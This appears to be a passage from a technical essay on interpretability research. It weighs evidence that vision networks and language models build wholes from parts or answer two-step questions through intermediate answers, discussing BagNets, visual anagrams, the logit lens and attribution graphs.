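Duede also cites adversarial images, in which tiny changes to the pixels make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. These images show that a wheel unit may respond to things that are not wheels, which counts against a neat correspondence between units and things in the world, but they don't show that the network is flat. If the altered pixels activate the wheel unit and it then activates the car unit, the network has passed an error from part to whole, as a hierarchical network should.

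This answer is convincing for curve detectors, which have passed many tests. It is less convincing for the car unit, because the published weights make a causal path plausible but don't show how much car recognition depends on that path.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

The strongest behavioural case against hierarchy comes from a network that can't combine distant parts at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet so that each of its final features depends on only a small square of the image. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores every patch separately for each class and averages the scores:

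class score = (g(patch₁) + … + g(patchₙ)) / n

Moving evidence from one place to another doesn't change the average, and the right combination of parts adds nothing beyond what each part adds separately. If each wheel adds 2 to the total for "bicycle" and a frame adds 1, an ordinary bicycle scores 5, but five loose wheels score 10.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With 33 by 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%, although each patch covers only about 2% of the image.

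This shows that the task can be solved without using the arrangement of an image's parts, but not that ordinary networks solve it that way. Brendel and Bethge tested several of them, including VGG-16, a popular network from 2014, on photographs that an algorithm had turned into textures. The algorithm keeps the statistics of a photograph's local features but scrambles its layout. People found these images much harder to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, for reasons the researchers say are not fully understood, so this result doesn't extend to them.

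Their other test looked for interactions between distant regions. They masked squares of the image one at a time, then all together. If a network adds up evidence, the separate drops in the class score should sum to the joint drop. If the score depends on having both a wheel and a frame, masking either one removes the entire score, so the separate drops sum to twice the joint drop. VGG-16 showed few interactions between regions more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

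### Ignoring arrangement and lacking parts

It is tempting to conclude that a network which ignores arrangement has no representation of parts. But these are separate claims, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Uses the arrangement | Ignores the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the whole from parts | Detects a car when wheels are below windows | Detects a car from any mix of wheels and windows |
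| Computes the whole without parts | Matches the car's outline to a single template | Detects a car from the overall colour and texture |

Scrambling an image can tell us which column a network belongs in, but the hierarchical and flat hypotheses differ over the row.

BagNets belong in the right-hand column, but their row is uncertain. Many of the patches that gave them the most evidence showed recognisable parts, such as flamingos' beaks, and animals' eyes and legs also contributed a lot. A BagNet that detected beaks and added them up would be hierarchical in a very simple way. But the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. And even when a beak provides the evidence, the network might compute "flamingo" directly from the patch's pixels, without a separate beak feature.

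The interaction test has the same limitation. A network that adds up the outputs of part detectors has no interactions between them but still computes the whole from the parts.

### Texture, shape and what shuffling removes

Around the time of the BagNets, Geirhos and colleagues created images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of a chair. People tended to classify these images by shape, but networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify them by texture, a tendency that became widely known as texture bias.

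In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test favoured this result. The textures included pieces of contour and colour, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A network that prefers texture when texture and shape conflict may still rely on shape when they agree.

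Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They showed 800 photographs from 16 categories to networks and to 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. They disturbed overall shape by cutting each image into nine tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by using 36 tiles. They reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the main edges.

A ResNet with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy on the smoothed images and 83% with nine shuffled tiles, but only 28% with 36 tiles. With 36 tiles, people kept 76%, a ResNet with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence.

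The results are good evidence that networks use more than fine texture, but they don't show which kind of information matters most, because the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape, so a stronger filter might have done more damage.

The drop from 83% to 28% is also weak evidence about arrangement. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the tiles are about 75 pixels wide when there are nine and 37 when there are 36. For a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, over 40% of the possible patches lie within a single tile when there are nine tiles, so the shuffle leaves them unchanged. With 36 tiles, only about 2% do, and the rest straddle a false edge. A network that did not use arrangement could therefore do well with the larger tiles and fail with the smaller ones.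 The smaller tiles also cut through many wheels and heads, so a network that relied on whole parts would do worse too.

### The same tiles, two different animals

A better test of arrangement keeps the pieces intact and changes only their positions. For such a test, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant.

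There are nine possible objects, and a network scores on a pair only if it labels both images correctly. Independent random guesses would get one pair in 81 right. A network that used only the contents of the tiles would never get a pair right, because it would give both images the same label. BagNets can also use information that crosses the borders between tiles, which might have helped, but they scored close to chance.

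The researchers tested 86 trained models. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores on the anagrams:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Both images in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The set seems small, since these percentages correspond to 17 and 56 pairs out of 72, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The best models came close to human performance. So it is no longer reasonable to say that image networks in general ignore arrangement, although some accurate networks make little use of it.

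A network's preference for shape over texture is a poor substitute for the anagram test. Training on images with altered textures greatly increased that preference but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can come to prefer shape by relying less on texture, without getting better at recognising how the pieces fit together.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention inside DINOv2, which had solved 61.11% of the pairs. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant patches. The position that collects information for the final answer could still attend to everything. The network therefore needed long-range communication between patches, especially in the middle layers.

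This still leaves the row of the table open, because the network might combine representations of ears, trunks and legs, or it might match the arrangement of raw patches to a template of an elephant. Both would need long-range attention, so an experimenter would have to edit the representation of a part to tell them apart, as Lepori and colleagues did with the judgements about pairs in their same-different task.

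### Parts that a network identifies from their surroundings

The anagrams also raise a problem for the idea that a network recognizes parts first. The same tile might belong to a wolf's head in one image and an elephant's leg in the other. A network can't tell which from the tile alone, so it must use the surrounding tiles to label it correctly.

Recent probing gives only limited evidence about the order in which features appear across layers. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed each layer of a vision transformer trained only to classify images, looking for object boundaries and each patch's distance from the camera. The boundary probe was already close to its best at layer 3, where the depth probe's average error was still about 1.08 metres. That error fell to 0.89 metres at layer 4 and 0.875 at layer 5. Sanghavi reports that the depth probe performs best at layer 8, two to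 three layers after the boundary probe, but the paper's table shows the same depth error at layers 5 and 8, so the gap is probably smaller than the paper suggests.

Sanghavi also erased the direction that the depth probe used, but measured the damage with a depth probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network uses depth to recognise anything. Boundaries and depth also aren't parts of an object.

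In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied actual parts using LLaVA and similar systems, in which CLIP's vision transformer turns an image into patch representations and a language model processes these alongside text. The test images showed people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 marked parts such as tails, ears and legs.

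To test whether a patch's representation encoded "tail", the researchers converted it at each layer of the language model into a ranking of words. The score is 1 if "tail" comes first and falls with the logarithm of its rank. The unedited models scored about 0.8 or higher on average. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words or word pieces, a score of 0.8 means that the right word ranks about eighth, not that the model is right 80% of the time.

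The researchers then stopped the patches of a part from attending to the rest of the image, although they could still attend to each other. They did this in the vision transformer, in the language model, or in both:

| Where attention is blocked | Effect on identifying the part |
|---|---|
| Language model only | Slightly worse |
| Vision transformer only | Somewhat worse, but mostly recovers in the language model |
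| Both | Collapses |

The vision transformer normally supplies most of the context, but the language model can largely compensate when that context is missing, which is another example of self-repair.

Some parts, such as a person's leg, remained almost as easy to identify with attention blocked in both places. But for most parts, the patches alone were not enough. For example, an isolated piece of a cat's tail may look like any other strip of fur.

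The experiment doesn't show which part of the missing context the network needs. Blocking attention isolates the tail from the cat as a whole, and from the cat's legs and the sofa behind it. The network might first recognise the cat and then use "cat" to interpret the strip of fur as a tail, or it might use the neighbouring parts directly. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by replacing the representation of "cat" with that of another animal while leaving the other parts unchanged.

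If recognising the whole helps the network identify the part, an edit to the part can easily come too late to affect recognition of the whole. This may have happened in the test on the 18 classes. Suppose an early layer detects a strip of fur, later layers combine it with other evidence to recognise a cat, and the network only then labels the strip as a tail. Erasing "tail" at that point would not affect recognition of the cat, but erasing the strip of fur earlier could prevent it. The best layer for a necessity test may therefore be one where the part is still hard to identify.

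## Two-step questions in language models

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might take the same two steps, representing Texas and using that representation to find Austin. Or it might go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because these words often appear together in its training text. It could also represent Texas without using it, or use both routes at once.

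The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has the form g(f(x)), where x is Dallas, f gives the state and g gives its capital. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, Texas, the bridge entity. They are mostly interested in answers the model gives immediately, because a model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" has put the bridge entity in its own input.

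Two-step questions are an imperfect analogy for parts and wholes. Texas is an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin, rather than a part of Austin. A photograph of a car also shows the wheels, whereas the question doesn't contain the word "Texas", so the model has to recall it. A model that reuses intermediate answers in two-step questions might still recognise composite concepts directly, without building them from their parts.

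Answering in two steps saves storage. Suppose a model can link 1,000 cities to their 50 states and answer ten questions about each state. This takes 1,000 facts about the cities and 500 about the states, whereas storing every answer directly for each city would take 10,000. But direct entries for a few of the most common questions take little space, so we might expect a model to use both methods.

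### How to look for the bridge entity

A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. If "Texas" ranks first at layer 15 and "Austin" at layer 25, the model seems to have found the state before the capital. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it can't memorise labels.

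Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, applied this kind of reading to three sizes of LLaMA-2. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they compared the score for the start of his name with its score when the prompt named another song or replaced "the singer" with "a plagiarist". The correct description gave the higher score about 70% of the time.

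To test the second hop, the researchers edited the activations to raise that score, then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both tests succeeded together about 40% of the time. If the first test's 70% success rate and the second's 60% were unrelated, both would succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the average doesn't show that the second hop is more likely to work when the first is clearer. But the results varied a lot between the 52 types of question, and for up to 23% of the types, evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80% of prompts.

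Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used another method of reading activations, Patchscopes. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they inserted the activations at "Imagine" into a second run of the model, in place of an "x" at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. The model then described what the activations stood for. Across six models, this recovered the bridge (here, John Lennon) for 41% to 78% of questions. When LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) first appeared at layer 16.2, at the end of the question.

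However, the method has many chances to succeed because it produces about 3,000 continuations per question, with 32 layers to copy from, 32 to copy to and three samples for each pair. It also didn't always recover the bridge more often when the model answered the whole question correctly. In LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 46% for both correct and incorrect answers.

The model may fail some questions because it identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue. For up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. Since a question counted if any of hundreds of pairs worked, this figure probably overstates how often lateness is the problem.

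### Tasks with and without a visible middle step

Both studies named the two relations in the question, which may encourage a model to take them one at a time. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, usually did not name the relations. They gave the model ten examples of inputs and answers, then a new input. The examples might pair films with years, for instance, and the model had to work out that each year was the director's year of birth. The 18 tasks also included translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and naming the capital of the country that contains a given park.

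They first measured how often models failed the combined task on examples where they could do each step separately. This is called the compositionality gap. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, it ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. They also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks:

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
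| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size brought smaller and smaller gains, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Reasoning models can write out the intermediate answer before using it, but even they sometimes failed to combine steps they could do separately.

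Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens on examples where the model got both steps and the combined task right. They scored the intermediate answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the lens ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. They took the best rank at any position in the query, and used the highest score at any layer to measure how compositional the processing was. Some tasks can be done in either order. For example, a model could translate a word before or after finding its opposite. For these tasks, they also checked for the intermediate answer from the other order.

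The main analysis covered the 12 tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model had at least ten usable examples. When the model gave the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Results could also differ between tasks with the same structure, as adding 10 and doubling left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling.

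Most individual examples were also clear-cut, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for the intermediate answer. An overall share of compositional examples would mean little, though, because it would depend on the researchers' choice of tasks. Accuracy wasn't much higher on tasks with a stronger trace (r² = 0.22).

### Why some tasks might skip the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a better predictor in the geometry of the model's embeddings. Each token has one vector for when the model reads it and another for when the model outputs it. For some tasks, adding the same vector t to every input's vector lands close to the vector for its answer:

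output vector of g(f(x)) ≈ input vector of x + t

The better this translation fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). The relation held in four other models, with an average r² of 0.66 across all five. The paper suggests that training can lead a model to treat a two-step function as a single step, and that the model composes the steps when it has no such direct representation.

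The correlation may partly reflect how similar each task's answers are to one another. Birth years, for example, are all similar numbers. If their output vectors are also similar, a translation from the average film to the average year will land fairly close to every correct answer, even if it contains no information about which film goes with which year. A good fit would then show that the answers are alike, not that the model can find the right one directly. An experimenter could check this by randomly reassigning the years among the films and fitting the translation again.

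### What a missing trace can and can't show

The logit lens only detects information that lies along the directions the model uses to output words. Suppose the output direction for "Texas" is (1, 0), but at layer 10 the model stores Texas along (0, 1). The lens then reads zero, though a later layer with weights on the second coordinate can still use the information. Biran and colleagues had already found that Patchscopes could recover the bridge from early layers where a projection like the lens's didn't rank it among the top words.

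Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly the same two patterns, but the relation with embedding geometry was weaker (r² = 0.30). They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to these intermediate answers. Like the logit lens, their version of Patchscopes was designed to predict the model's next token, so it can miss some of the same information.

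The film task is particularly hard for the lens because it detects only the first token of a name, which for Martin Scorsese may be just "Martin". A model could represent the director well enough to find his birth year without being about to say "Martin". An English antonym is often a single token, so the lens has a better chance of detecting it. It would also be surprising if the model had stored the director's birth year separately for each film, so there is a serious possibility that it represents the director in a form the lens can't read.

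Some correct answers might be lucky guesses that use neither route. If a model could recall both facts for 500 films but picked each year at random from a 20-year range, it would be right about 25 times, enough to pass the ten-example threshold. Those examples would show no trace of the director because the model never identified one.

A model might not use an intermediate answer that is visible in its activations. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick took activations from a run that was finding the German for one word's opposite and inserted them into a run that was finding the Spanish for another word's opposite. If the activations held only the first word's opposite, the model should have favoured the Spanish translation of that opposite.

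The score for that translation rose by 0.20, which suggests that later layers can use the intermediate answer. But the score for the German translation rose by 0.24, so the copied activations must also have carried something about the German task. Much of the effect was damage to the original answer, whose score fell by 0.95. On questions about the companies that make products, copying had a larger effect where the lens showed a trace than where it didn't.

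On this evidence, language models probably reach a usable intermediate answer in some tasks. The evidence that they skip this step in others is weaker. A stronger test would be to train a probe to find the director's representation, replace it with another director's, and check whether the year changes to match.

### How an attribution graph is made

Attribution graphs don't require the researcher to guess the intermediate answer in advance. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one for a single prompt. The first step is to train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. The transcoder replaces the model's feed-forward layers with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can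 contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

They then run the prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between them

If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to an Austin feature is 0.5, it adds 1 to the Austin feature's input. In the graph, an error node represents whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, with no explanation of where it came from. An algorithm then removes the least influential nodes and connections, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Finally, researchers group related features by hand.

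In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller production model that Anthropic released in 2024. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features. Together with features for naming a capital, the Texas features promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the Texas features.

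The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by editing the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so this is good evidence that the model can use its representation of the state to choose the capital.

### How much the shortcut contributes

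The swap doesn't show which route matters more, partly because the researchers suppress each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. Suppose the score for Austin is 0.4 times the Texas signal plus 0.6 times a direct signal from Dallas, and the score for Sacramento is 0.4 times the California signal. Each signal is normally 1 when present.

| Edit | Score for Austin | Score for Sacramento | Answer |
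|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | Austin |
| Texas set to 0, California to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Austin |
| Texas set to −1, California to 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Sacramento |

The direct route is stronger in this example, but the last edit still changes the answer by making Texas lower Austin's score. To compare the routes, an experimenter would need to keep the edits within their normal range and measure the direct and mediated effects on the scores.

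Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories later found the same combination of routes in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. It activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", but it also had paths that ran straight from Dallas to Austin. On this question, both models therefore look partly hierarchical and partly flat.

### What the graphs leave out

The graphs do not show why attention moves information from one place to another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms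 of features.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when a feature's inactivity affects the answer. On some prompts, error nodes hide most of the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that this model uses the two-step route at least sometimes, but not how often.

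Each graph also covers just one prompt, and transcoders can split a geometric structure into separate pieces. If a model answers a family of questions by adding the same vector to each input, as Khandelwal and Pavlick propose, a transcoder might represent this as many features that each link one input to one answer. The graph would correctly show that the model goes directly from input to answer, but it would look as if the model had memorised each fact separately.

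### Ruling out memorised answers

A question only tests composition if the model hasn't already stored its answer. Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions with stored answers by leaving out part of each prompt. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", because it had linked the song to her without needing the word "performer". They also dropped it if the model gave her name for "The spouse of the performer is". This left between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. However, a question could pass both checks even if the model had memorised the full question and its answer.

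*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, looked at the training data instead. It introduced SOCRATES, a set of questions that excludes any whose starting entity and answer occur together in documents from several training collections. The best-known example in this field, which starts from Dallas and has the answer Austin, would be excluded because the two surely appear together in many documents. On SOCRATES, models were much better at combining facts when they could write out the steps than when they had to answer immediately. Their success also varied sharply with the type of question.

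*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, cites a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once questions with direct shortcuts were removed. The survey concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. But entities that rarely appear together may also be less familiar, so some of the drop could come from harder facts. A test that removes every shortcut also measures only what a model can do without one, so it doesn't show whether the model takes the shortcut or the two-step route on the Dallas question, where both are available.

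We can also test for two-step reasoning by editing a model's facts. If we changed the stored capital of Texas to Houston, a model that first works out that Dallas is in Texas should now name Houston as the capital of Dallas's state. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which such edits didn't carry over to questions that depend on the edited fact. The survey describes work that attributes this to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last. The findings of Biran and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the second hop happens in later layers, it may use a copy of the fact that the edit didn't change.

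Training a model from scratch gives the experimenter full control over which answers it could have memorised. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) did this with synthetic facts and, according to Khandelwal and Pavlick, identified a circuit for multi-hop reasoning. The title refers to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only starts to generalise after much longer training. On two-step questions, such a network would first store pairs of questions and answers and later form a circuit that can combine facts in new ways, so it could look flat early in training and become hierarchical later.

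### Work from 2026

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) re-examines the order that Biran and colleagues described, using questions with two, three and four hops to test whether the hops follow the order of the layers. If the final answer became readable before the bridge, that would suggest that the model doesn't always have to find the bridge first, although the bridge might already be present in a form that the reading method can't detect.

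*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) claims in its title that what a model saw in pretraining limits how well it can combine facts. If so, tests on famous people and places will overstate how well models do this in general.

*ADAG* (2026), which automatically labels the groups in attribution graphs, returns to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering some groups had hardly any effect, leaving "Austin" with a probability of about 96%. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. The model evidently had the state available, but it could have associated Texas with Dallas without using Texas to find Austin.

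Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, but it was still the most likely answer, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. Judging by its label, the group seems to mix the city with the state, so steering it could weaken both the direct route and the route through the state. A stronger edit might also have lowered the probability further. The result is therefore not clear evidence for a direct route. An experimenter could learn more by editing only the state's features, on questions where the city and the capital rarely appear together in the training data.
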